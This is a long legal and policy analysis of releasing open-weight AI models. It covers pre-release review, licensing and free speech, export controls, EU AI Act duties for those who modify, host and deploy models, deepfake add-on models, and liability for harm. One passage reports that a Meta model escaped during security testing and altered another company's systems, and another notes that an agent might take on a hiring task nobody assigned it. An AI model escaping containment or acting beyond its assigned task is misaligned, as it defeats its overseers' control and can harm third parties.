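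MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the government to review open and closed models alike and ban those that fail, but he opposes banning models just for being open. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during security testing and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that business decision should exempt that version from the same tests.

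Reviewers can test a version of the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer to critics who say testing is pointless if users can remove the safeguards afterwards than MacCarthy's, which is that people can strip safeguards from closed models too. He is right, but the point doesn't help much, since the company behind a closed model can shut down the service.

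Others would rather reward safe releases than punish unsafe ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy brief from October 2026, proposes giving the leading American laboratories the protection from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Companies could then plan around American models, and the public would get a safety check that no developer now has to accept. If a model failed its evaluation just before a promised date, the evaluators would need the power to delay the release.

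Hedlin proposes that the government commit tens of billions of dollars in advance to pay developers, but only if they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The money would attract companies that struggle to fund models they give away. But if officials tested safety by measuring refusals instead of tamper resistance, they could spend a great deal on safeguards that people can remove in an afternoon.

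### Licensing and free speech

A government could go further and require a permit before anyone publishes the weights of a very capable model. The main argument for this is that publication is irreversible. A developer is also a poor judge of its own model, because it profits from the release while other people bear most of the harm. A permit system limited to the few models above a danger limit would not affect ordinary research.

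In the United States, such a system would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), defends a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have restricted the release of models capable of mass harm. They argue that a model's weights almost never express a person's ideas, because nobody writes them and nobody can read them. Since the bill regulated what weights do, they expect that courts would ask only whether it served a substantial public interest without restricting much more expression than necessary, and they think it would pass that test.

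Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view, arguing that a language model's weights encode human writing that the developers chose and arranged, much as an editor compiles an anthology. People can't read the weights directly, but they can't read the pits on a compact disc either, and the law still protects the music. Paradis would therefore require the government to show that a restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That standard is much harder to meet, though not impossible in matters of national security.

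Paradis makes a good point about readability, but it doesn't settle the matter. A disc reproduces a work that someone composed, whereas a model produces sentences that nobody has chosen. A permit system would also target the model's ability to break into computers. The argument about editorial choice is stronger for a project like Apertus, whose makers deliberately selected and filtered their data and explained why. Even in that case, the paper, code and documentation are more obviously speech than the weights.

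How a licensing system makes decisions may matter more than whether model weights count as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet it still classifies limits on open release as a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, which American courts view with particular suspicion. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* concludes that any licensing system should include free-speech protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 case on film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and face prompt review by a court. Those rules would also help a university, which could lose a project's funding while it waited for a decision.

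### Export controls and foreign releases

Export controls let a government stop a technology from reaching particular countries. They suit goods that pass through customs and companies that know their customers. Published weights involve neither, and Just Security notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule left out open models. That rule never took effect in practice, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November.

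The first American export control on AI models applied to closed ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The order was therefore effective but crude. The next day, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it regardless of borders, Lawfare reported.

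Z.AI's release illustrates the foreign-release objection, which also applies to licensing. If one country restricts its developers, users can turn to models from another country, and the first country loses influence over how safe those models are. The objection is strongest where foreign models are equally good. GLM-5.2 could not replace Mythos 5 for hacking, so the order still kept some hacking capability from people abroad, at least for some months.

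Khawam argues that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish. The November rule therefore restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims, and argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

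MacCarthy also relies on those firms to enforce his ban. Most people get open models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and American law can reach both. A ban would push a dangerous model onto the kind of sites that trade in stolen credit cards, where few ordinary businesses would look for it. Sceptics answer that criminals would look there, and the history of Stable Diffusion suggests they would find it.

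Which side is right in a given case probably depends on the model's size. A home computer could run Stable Diffusion, so no cloud company could have stopped its abuse. Someone who illegally downloaded a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would still need a room full of expensive machines or a cloud provider willing to rent them. A ban would hinder most criminals for as long as the dangerous abilities required a very large model, but it would hardly hinder a hostile government. To deal with such governments, MacCarthy looks to an agreement between the United States and China on narrow dangers that threaten both, with access to the American market as leverage.

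### The case that restriction reduces safety

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions may move risky activity out of sight instead of preventing it. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the processors that advanced AI needs, according to research he cites. For most other countries, downloading weights is the realistic way to run a capable model under their own control. If richer countries closed that route without offering another, users would turn to unofficial copies, smuggled hardware and suppliers beyond Western rules, where nobody could audit them.

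His evidence comes from related cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled chips in about eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would give up if evasion became harder, and the argument depends on that number. An employee who ignores an office rule is also in a very different position from a criminal who needs a supercomputer.

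Gomes limits his claim to restriction "without governed alternatives", and that limited claim is persuasive. It supports hosted access at low prices, approved downloads for foreign universities, and full release of the many models that pose little danger. His own alternative is to build controls into chips so that processors could verify what they were running. That would take years and wouldn't affect hardware already in use, so a research group can't plan a release around it today.

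### Two models compared

The table applies these points to Apertus and to a hypothetical model with serious hacking ability. Once fine-tuned, the hypothetical model breaks into most simulated company networks, while the best open model does so only occasionally.

| Decision | Apertus | Model with serious hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Test the altered model as well as the planned version, and keep the results | The same, with a danger limit fixed beforehand and an outside team on the attack |
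| Vetted researchers | A short period, mainly for specialists in its languages and in medicine | Several months for security firms and government institutes, on the developer's machines |
| Hosted access | Helpful for finding everyday errors, but no reason to hold back the weights | Needed, with logs, identity checks and early access for defenders |
| Smaller version first | Unnecessary, so publish both sizes together | Only if the smaller version stays below the limit after fine-tuning |
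| Delay | None beyond the time that testing takes | Until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it exploits and new tests confirm this |
| Licence | An open one, to keep the EU exemption available | No substitute for testing, since attackers will ignore it |
| Full weights | Publish | Withhold while the altered model exceeds the limit and outperforms existing open models; if others catch up, ask outside experts to judge the added risk |
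| Afterwards | Keep a channel for reports, warn builders of products, and test each new version | If withheld, guard the weights and repeat the comparison regularly; if published, watch for modified copies and alert hosts |

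## Assigning duties to those who modify, host and deploy the model

Once the Apertus weights are public, AI Singapore can retrain them, Hugging Face can host them, and any company can build them into a hiring tool. The duties these parties have under the AI Act depend mainly on whether they count as the provider of a model or of an AI system. Someone who fine-tunes a model almost never becomes its provider, because the European Commission has set the threshold very high. A company that repurposes a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system far more easily, though that rule does not apply until December 2027. A site that hosts models has few duties until someone tells it that a file is illegal.

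### When a modifier becomes a provider

Recital 97 of the Act states that people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) infers from this and the Act's definition of a provider that someone who modifies a model can become a provider. Neither the paper nor the Act specifies how large the change has to be.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it use a fixed figure instead.

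| What the modifier knows | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|
| The original training computation, or enough to estimate it | One third of that amount |
| Only that the original model has systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Neither the computation nor any sign of systemic risk | A third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations |

The fallback figures are usually much lower than the real threshold. For the larger Apertus model, a third of the training computation is about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 67 times the fallback. A modifier is therefore more likely to become a provider if the releaser keeps the training computation secret, which the open-source exemption allows. However, modifiers can often estimate the training computation, because anyone can count the parameters in the file and many releasers report the number of training tokens.

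The new provider's duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it publishes the result under an open licence, the open-source exemption should also lift its documentation duty. However, a modifier who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on all four extra duties in Article 55, because the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities.

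### Fine-tuning Apertus

Suppose a hospital in Lyon fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on 15 million tokens of clinical notes, about as much text as a hundred novels. The usual formula gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^6) = 6.3 × 10^18 operations.

That is about a millionth of the computation that trained the model, and the threshold is over 300,000 times higher. To reach it, the hospital would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, about a third as much text as the Swiss team used.

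Much larger projects also stay below the threshold. Teaching the model a new language with 100 billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the original training. That would exceed the fallback figure, though, so the project's developer could become a provider if the amount of computation used to train Apertus were unknown.

### Removing safeguards below the threshold

Someone could remove the model's refusals with a similarly small amount of training. They would also be far below the threshold and would normally have no duties as a provider, even though their change could affect public safety much more than the hospital's.

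A regulator could reply that the one-third figure is only a sign, and that the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. This argument is strongest for a model with systemic risk. If fine-tuning removes such a model's refusals to help with a biological attack, its systemic risk has arguably changed a great deal, even if the fine-tuning took little computation. But the modifier could answer that the model has no more knowledge than before. The modifier could also point out that the Commission ignores safeguards when a provider argues that its model poses no systemic risk, so it can hardly treat removing them as creating that risk. The regulator's argument is weaker for Apertus, which the Act does not presume to have systemic risk. There, the regulator would probably have to show that complying with harmful requests is a new capability.

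Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the computation threshold and add a "consequence scan", a simple structured check for new risks. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found a major risk. They point out that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. Without the scan, they argue, an organisation could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to test the result. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would usually pass, but fine-tuning on news reports about people accused of crimes might not, because the model could start accusing the wrong person.

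This proposal covers more of the real danger, but it would do little about people who strip safeguards on purpose, since they would be unlikely to report the consequences they want. Small firms acting in good faith would bear most of the burden and lose the certainty of a threshold they can calculate.

Regulators could also measure the change directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, considers comparing a model's abilities or its individual answers before and after a modification, as well as using proxies such as computation. Comparing answers would reveal lost refusals if the questions included harmful requests. The European Commission (2025) reports that the centre's work informed its guidelines, but the Commission chose a proxy for the indicative sign.

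Even if removing safeguards made someone a provider, this would often achieve little. For a model without systemic risk, that person would have to describe their fine-tuning data and adopt a copyright policy, but wouldn't have to restore the safeguards. An anonymous hobbyist might not be placing the model on the market at all. Whether removing safeguards makes someone a provider matters most for models with systemic risk, because the new provider would have to assess and reduce that risk.

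The final guidelines leave another gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation draft would also have made a modifier a provider if the modification brought the total training compute above 10^25 operations. The final guidelines contain no such rule. Suppose a university trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and a company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the company added only 31% of the original amount, so it isn't clear that either would have to notify the Commission.

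### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission argues that not every modification of a model needs to make the modifier a new provider. It draws a comparison with EU product rules, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. It expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly and to use enough new data that summarizing the data is worthwhile.

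For models with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. This suggests that the provider should foresee smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and allow for them in its risk assessment.

The Commission made the threshold a proportion so that it would apply equally to large and small models, since fine-tuning a larger model on the same text takes more computation. It concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more computation. The threshold seems reasonable for ordinary models, because a much lower one would create paperwork for most of the people behind the hundred or so known derivatives of Apertus, with little benefit to the public.

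SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, divided responsibility differently. Anyone who fine-tuned a very large model using more than a set amount of computation, and at more than a minimum cost, would have become the responsible developer of a new model. Otherwise, the modified copy would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm. In principle, this dealt with safeguard removal better than the EU's one-third rule does, but it would have made developers of open-weight models answer for fine-tuning they could neither see nor stop. The bill would not have affected Apertus, whose training was far too small.

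*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses other duties for original developers, such as preventing fine-tuning that uses too much computation or would weaken safeguards. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could block such changes, but a university could not once it had published a model's weights.

### Turning a general-purpose system to a high-risk use

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that someone else first supplied if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose so that a system that was not high-risk becomes high-risk. The last rule, Article 25(1)(c), matters most for chatbots because it applies even without a technical change.

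Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't altered the underlying model. It then needs technical documentation, a risk-management process and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The paper is part of a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

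A firm that downloads Apertus and builds the same tool would also be the provider of a high-risk system, under the ordinary definition. Weights alone are not a system, so the firm has developed a new one. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a firm that takes an existing service, such as a hosted Apertus chatbot, and uses it to rank applicants.

It is less clear how much use makes a deployer a provider. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results. Schnurr is less sure about cases where staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. A workable test might be whether the chatbot's output determines which candidates remain under consideration. Universities face the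 same problem when lecturers grade exams by hand against sample answers written by a chatbot. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain.

Article 25 fits AI agents badly because it assumes that a person chose the system's purpose, whereas agents plan and act with little supervision. An agent with access to a company's files might start ranking applicants although nobody told it to.

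Hacker and Holweg would also apply the rule about names to general-purpose models, by analogy. A firm named PromptCompany would then become the provider of an open model if it called its internal copy "PromptCompany-GPT", but not if it called it "UnicornGPT". The analogy seems weak, because the rule covers only high-risk systems and the Commission's guidelines require a significant change to the model before another firm becomes its provider.

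Some changes create new risks without making anyone a new provider. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set alarm levels on the ward. The supplier of the first system retrains it under a plan declared in advance, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system and each system still complies when judged alone. A similar problem could arise if a builder replaced Apertus with Apertus 1.5 in one part of a larger system.

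### What a builder can demand from an exempt releaser

The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets out what the original provider of a system must do for a company that takes over as provider under Article 25. The original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly specifies that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. These duties apply only to providers of systems, so a university that published only weights does not have them.

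Article 25(4) does apply to such a university, because it covers anyone who supplies a model used in a high-risk system. The supplier and the builder must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A university may therefore not have to write documentation for builders in general, but still have to agree terms with a builder whose product is high-risk. This would help the company behind the dosing app in the earlier example if the app counted as a high-risk medical device.

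A written agreement seems unworkable for a download, because the builder may never contact the university, and the university can't negotiate with everyone who takes a copy. The university could publish a standard document with the weights saying what it will provide, but a court might not accept that as an agreement. The Omnibus makes breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines, so a research group should at least reply when the builder of a high-risk system asks for information.

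### The new dates

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have applied to listed uses from August 2026. Legislators said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make child abuse images or non-consensual sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 25, for listed uses such as hiring and exam scoring |
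| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A hiring tool that reaches the market before December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch such tools early and then change them as little as possible.

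Since August 2026, transparency rules have required deployers to label the deepfakes they publish, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (高, 2026). National authorities will supervise most deployers, but many countries are behind schedule. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their contact point was, and only eight had done so by March 2026.

### Deepfake models and the new ban

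People who adapt image generators show how little the one-third rule covers. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), counted downloadable models that people had adapted to depict real individuals. On Civitai, it found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. It also examined about 2,080 deepfake versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open image model, and 96% of these depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

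The study counted models, so it does not show how many pictures people made with them. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, and they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", but uploaders may have disguised their intentions to comply with the site's rules. The researchers could not count privately shared models.

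Most of these models are LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a base model without retraining all of it. Online guides suggest someone can make one from 20 images in about 15 minutes on a single graphics card. The Commission's guidelines mention an image generator that took 200,000 processor-hours to train. A third of that is about 67,000 hours, more than 250,000 times as long as making a LoRA takes. LoRA makers are therefore very unlikely to become providers of general-purpose models.

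The ban in the European Parliament and Council's Omnibus doesn't depend on computation. It covers both systems meant to make non-consensual sexual images and systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images "without requiring significant technical modification". Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make such images. Someone acting privately is not a deployer under the Act, so other laws have to cover them.

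How far the ban affects open image models depends partly on what counts as a system. An add-on file is only part of a model, so its uploader could argue that they have not supplied a system. If installing the file is a significant technical modification, the maker of the base model may not be responsible for the result. Installing a free, ready-made file hardly seems significant, but training a new one might be. The legislators' examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training and content filters. Someone who releases weights can use all of these, but other people can undo the refusal training and remove the filters.

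### What hosts have to do

A site that only stores other people's models is not their provider under the AI Act, so the more important law for hosts is the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms. The AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act shows. Under those rules, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that a user uploads, provided it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly once it does. It must let people report such material but has no general duty to search everything it stores.

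These rules suit pictures better than models. A fake nude of a real woman may be plainly illegal, but a model file that could produce one could also produce an ordinary portrait. A host that receives a complaint has to decide whether the file itself is illegal. The new ban may make that decision easier when an uploader openly advertises a sexual purpose.

Hosts can also set stricter rules. Hugging Face prohibits content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues found that about 4% of the models they examined there were deepfake models (197 of 5,158), compared with about 18% on Civitai (1,884 of 10,191). The comparison is rough because the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs. Civitai banned suggestive depictions of real people but did not explicitly ban models of them, so uploaders could advertise such a model with innocent pictures.

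Enforcement seems to work when hosts take it seriously. Civitai strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no models designed to make them. A single user had uploaded 975 of the deepfake models, so banning a few accounts could have removed a fair number. The count ended in December 2024, and Civitai's rules may have changed since then. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, refers readers to a Civitai policy update.

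### Who has which duties

The table shows the position under EU law, including the high-risk rules that are still to come.

| Actor | Main duties | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser of a general-purpose model | A provider's duties, reduced if the model is open-source, and a written agreement with builders of high-risk systems | It is unclear how the agreement would work for downloads |
| Modifier below the one-third threshold | Normally none as a model provider | Removing safeguards takes far less computation |
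| Modifier above the threshold | Documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary for the modification, plus the systemic-risk duties if the original model had them | Hardly any modification is this large |
| Builder of a high-risk system | A high-risk provider's full duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Systems already on the market stay outside until their design changes significantly |
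| Deployer | Operating high-risk systems properly and labelling deepfakes, plus a provider's duties if it turns a system to a high-risk use | It is unclear when everyday office use becomes high-risk |
| Host | A way to report illegal material, and prompt removal once it knows of any | It is often unclear whether a model file is itself illegal |
| Private user | None as a deployer | Victims have to rely on criminal and civil law |

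## Deciding who pays when someone is harmed

An injured person has to claim damages under civil liability law, because the AI Act gives them no right to damages. In the EU, a company that builds a university's free model into a product will usually have to pay for injuries caused by the product's defects, even if it was careful, while the university usually won't. In the United States, the victim normally has to prove that someone was careless. If a criminal used a copy with its safeguards removed, the victim may get nothing in either place. No court appears to have ordered a releaser of open weights to pay for an injury someone suffered through a downloaded copy, so lawyers can only predict how such a case would go.

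### Liability without fault

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the new law, states that it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the old directive, which left the meaning of "product" uncertain for new technologies. Both versions of Apertus were released before that date, but a company that builds one of them into a new product in 2027 should come under the new rules for that product.

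The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It does not treat information or the "mere source code" of a program as a product. It is unclear whether a bare file of weights is one. Weights resemble information in that they do nothing until a program runs them, but they also determine what the program does. The question matters less once someone has built the weights into a working product, because any item, "tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer integrates into a product can be a component of it.

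A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need, and they expect more of high-risk products such as life-sustaining medical devices. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe, so a notice telling patients to check every answer with a doctor would give a company only limited protection. A product isn't defective just because a better version comes out later.

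The directive covers only some kinds of loss.

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after a chatbot gives a wrong dose | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
| Family photos that a faulty AI assistant deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| A medically recognised illness caused by fake nude images | Yes, if a defect in the product caused it |
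| The loss of privacy from the same images, without illness | No |
| A job that an applicant loses to a biased hiring tool | No |
| A hospital's lost income after a cyberattack | No, because only natural persons can claim |

The directive therefore suits accidents much better than it suits discrimination or abuse, which are among the harms people most often associate with AI.

### Easier proof

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. That could be nearly impossible with a language model, so the European Union gave claimants several kinds of help. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to compile documents that don't yet exist. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

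The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. A builder's breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules might count once those rules apply. If the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

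If a case is so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving it even with the disclosed evidence, they only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes them, so the "as is" clause in a typical open licence does not protect the manufacturer from an injured patient's claim.

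### From the university to the company

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The AI Act also uses the term "commercial activity", and universities face the same uncertainty about it under both laws. But the directive's recitals are more favourable to universities than the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act. Under recital 14, the directive does not cover uploading free software to an open repository unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity, and supply by a nonprofit is normally not considered commercial. The directive does apply if the supplier demands users' personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

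The choice of licence matters less under the directive than under the AI Act. A research-only model would not fit the directive's description of free software, which anyone may run and change. But a manufacturer also escapes liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market, and a university that published the model non-commercially could use that defence.

Under recital 15, a company that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work. The company can't use the directive to recover the compensation it pays from the university, because the university isn't liable under it. This rule seems fair in most cases, since the company chose the model, earns money from the product and can test it before selling it. It is harsher on the company if the university published little about how it made the model.

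If a commercial releaser's model was defective and made the product defective, the releaser and the builder are both liable, and the victim can collect the whole sum from either. Suppose a court awards €300,000 and the builder has only €50,000 left. The victim can collect all €300,000 from the releaser, which can then seek repayment from the builder but may recover little of it. The releaser can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the product's design or the builder's instructions. If the releaser is a small software firm, it can also have the builder agree in advance not to seek repayment from it, though that doesn't affect the victim's rights.

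If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act's open-source exemption weakens this protection, because the victim has one fewer defendant to sue when a foreign releaser doesn't need a representative.

### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The AI Act's one-third computation threshold plays no part in this test, so a few hours of fine-tuning could be enough.

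Someone who modifies a product isn't liable if they prove that the defect was in a part their change did not affect. A mechanic who replaced a car's brakes can use this defence if the seat belt was faulty. It is harder to use for a language model, because fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout the file.

Read literally, the directive could leave a commercial releaser that uses an open licence responsible for whatever strangers do to its model's weights. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. A court would probably require more specific authorisation or consent, since under recital 18 a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making it technically possible or not prohibiting it. A releaser that promotes a particular derivative on its own website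 would have a weaker defence.

Gomes assigns product liability for models with missing safeguards to the "deployers of modified models". This is too broad, because a business that merely uses a modified model is not its manufacturer. But he is right that liability does little about non-commercial misuse. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and posts the copy for free is not supplying it commercially, however dangerous the copy is.

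### What national fault law still covers

The directive leaves national law on fault and contracts in place, so a victim can still sue the university for carelessness even though the directive doesn't apply to the university. They may also be able to claim for losses the directive excludes, such as damage to privacy. But they will usually have to prove what the university did wrong and how it led to the harm, without the directive's presumptions to help them.

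The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, then announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *How Should AI Liability Work*, an article in the American newsletter Hyperdimensional, mentions the withdrawal but wrongly suggests that Europe's expanded liability rules don't apply to AI systems at all. The Product Liability Directive expressly covers them. A releaser outside that directive still faces differing national rules, and a dated record of its testing may be its best defence under any of them.

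### The American route

Injury claims in the United States depend mainly on state tort law, and the most general claim is negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a foreseeable injury. In the 2026 law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models. Such models greatly benefit people who never pay the developer, and he argues that making developers pay for all misuse would fail to account for those benefits.

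People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owe others reasonable care. Courts sometimes make exceptions for ordinary commerce. A car dealer, for example, doesn't have to check that a customer has a driving licence.

To decide whether a defendant breached the duty, courts often compare the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Under a well-known formula, skipping the precaution is careless if

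*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *P* is the reduction in the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Forty attempts to strip the safeguards from the larger Apertus model would cost about $55,000 in computing, by the earlier estimate. If those tests would cut the chance of a $20 million loss by one percentage point, they would save an expected $200,000, and it would be careless to skip them. If they would cut it by only a tenth of a point, the expected saving would be $20,000. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute this way of defining negligence, and nobody can measure *P* accurately for a new model.

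Industry practice gives courts firmer evidence. Lawfare says courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards and customs as a strong sign of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a shipping case in which the court based its judgment on the low cost of a working radio compared with the cargo lost without one. For open weights, a court might consult the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, although it is voluntary and covers only models near the frontier. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, would focus on how carefully the people behind a system worked. That approach suits research releases because the team's work on the published version ends on a known date.

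The victim must also show that the breach made a difference. If a university skipped a test, the victim has to show that running it would have led the university to withhold or change the model. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear, especially if the injury is exactly what the missing precaution was meant to prevent.

American product liability can be stricter, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan also lists open release among the situations that product liability doesn't or may not cover, because it applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect different rules to suit different uses of AI. When a university offers a model as a free download, negligence will probably be the main claim.

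### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling so far concerns a closed service. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with Character Technologies' chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. Courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true at that stage, so the court did not decide whether either company had caused the death.

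The court held that the chatbot app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. It also accepted that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

The court's ruling on Google matters most to releasers. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the chatbot's underlying model began at Google. The court found that Google had not supplied a component if this meant only that Character Technologies had used similar technology, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and the computing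 services that the app needed, and that was enough for the claim to go ahead.

This helps a university that publishes a method, but it doesn't settle the case of a university that publishes weights. A builder that downloads weights puts the university's file inside its product instead of making its own model from a paper. The second test for component makers is more reassuring, because a university that never hears from the builder can hardly participate in designing the product. That would change if the university developed the product jointly with the builder or gave it tailored technical support.

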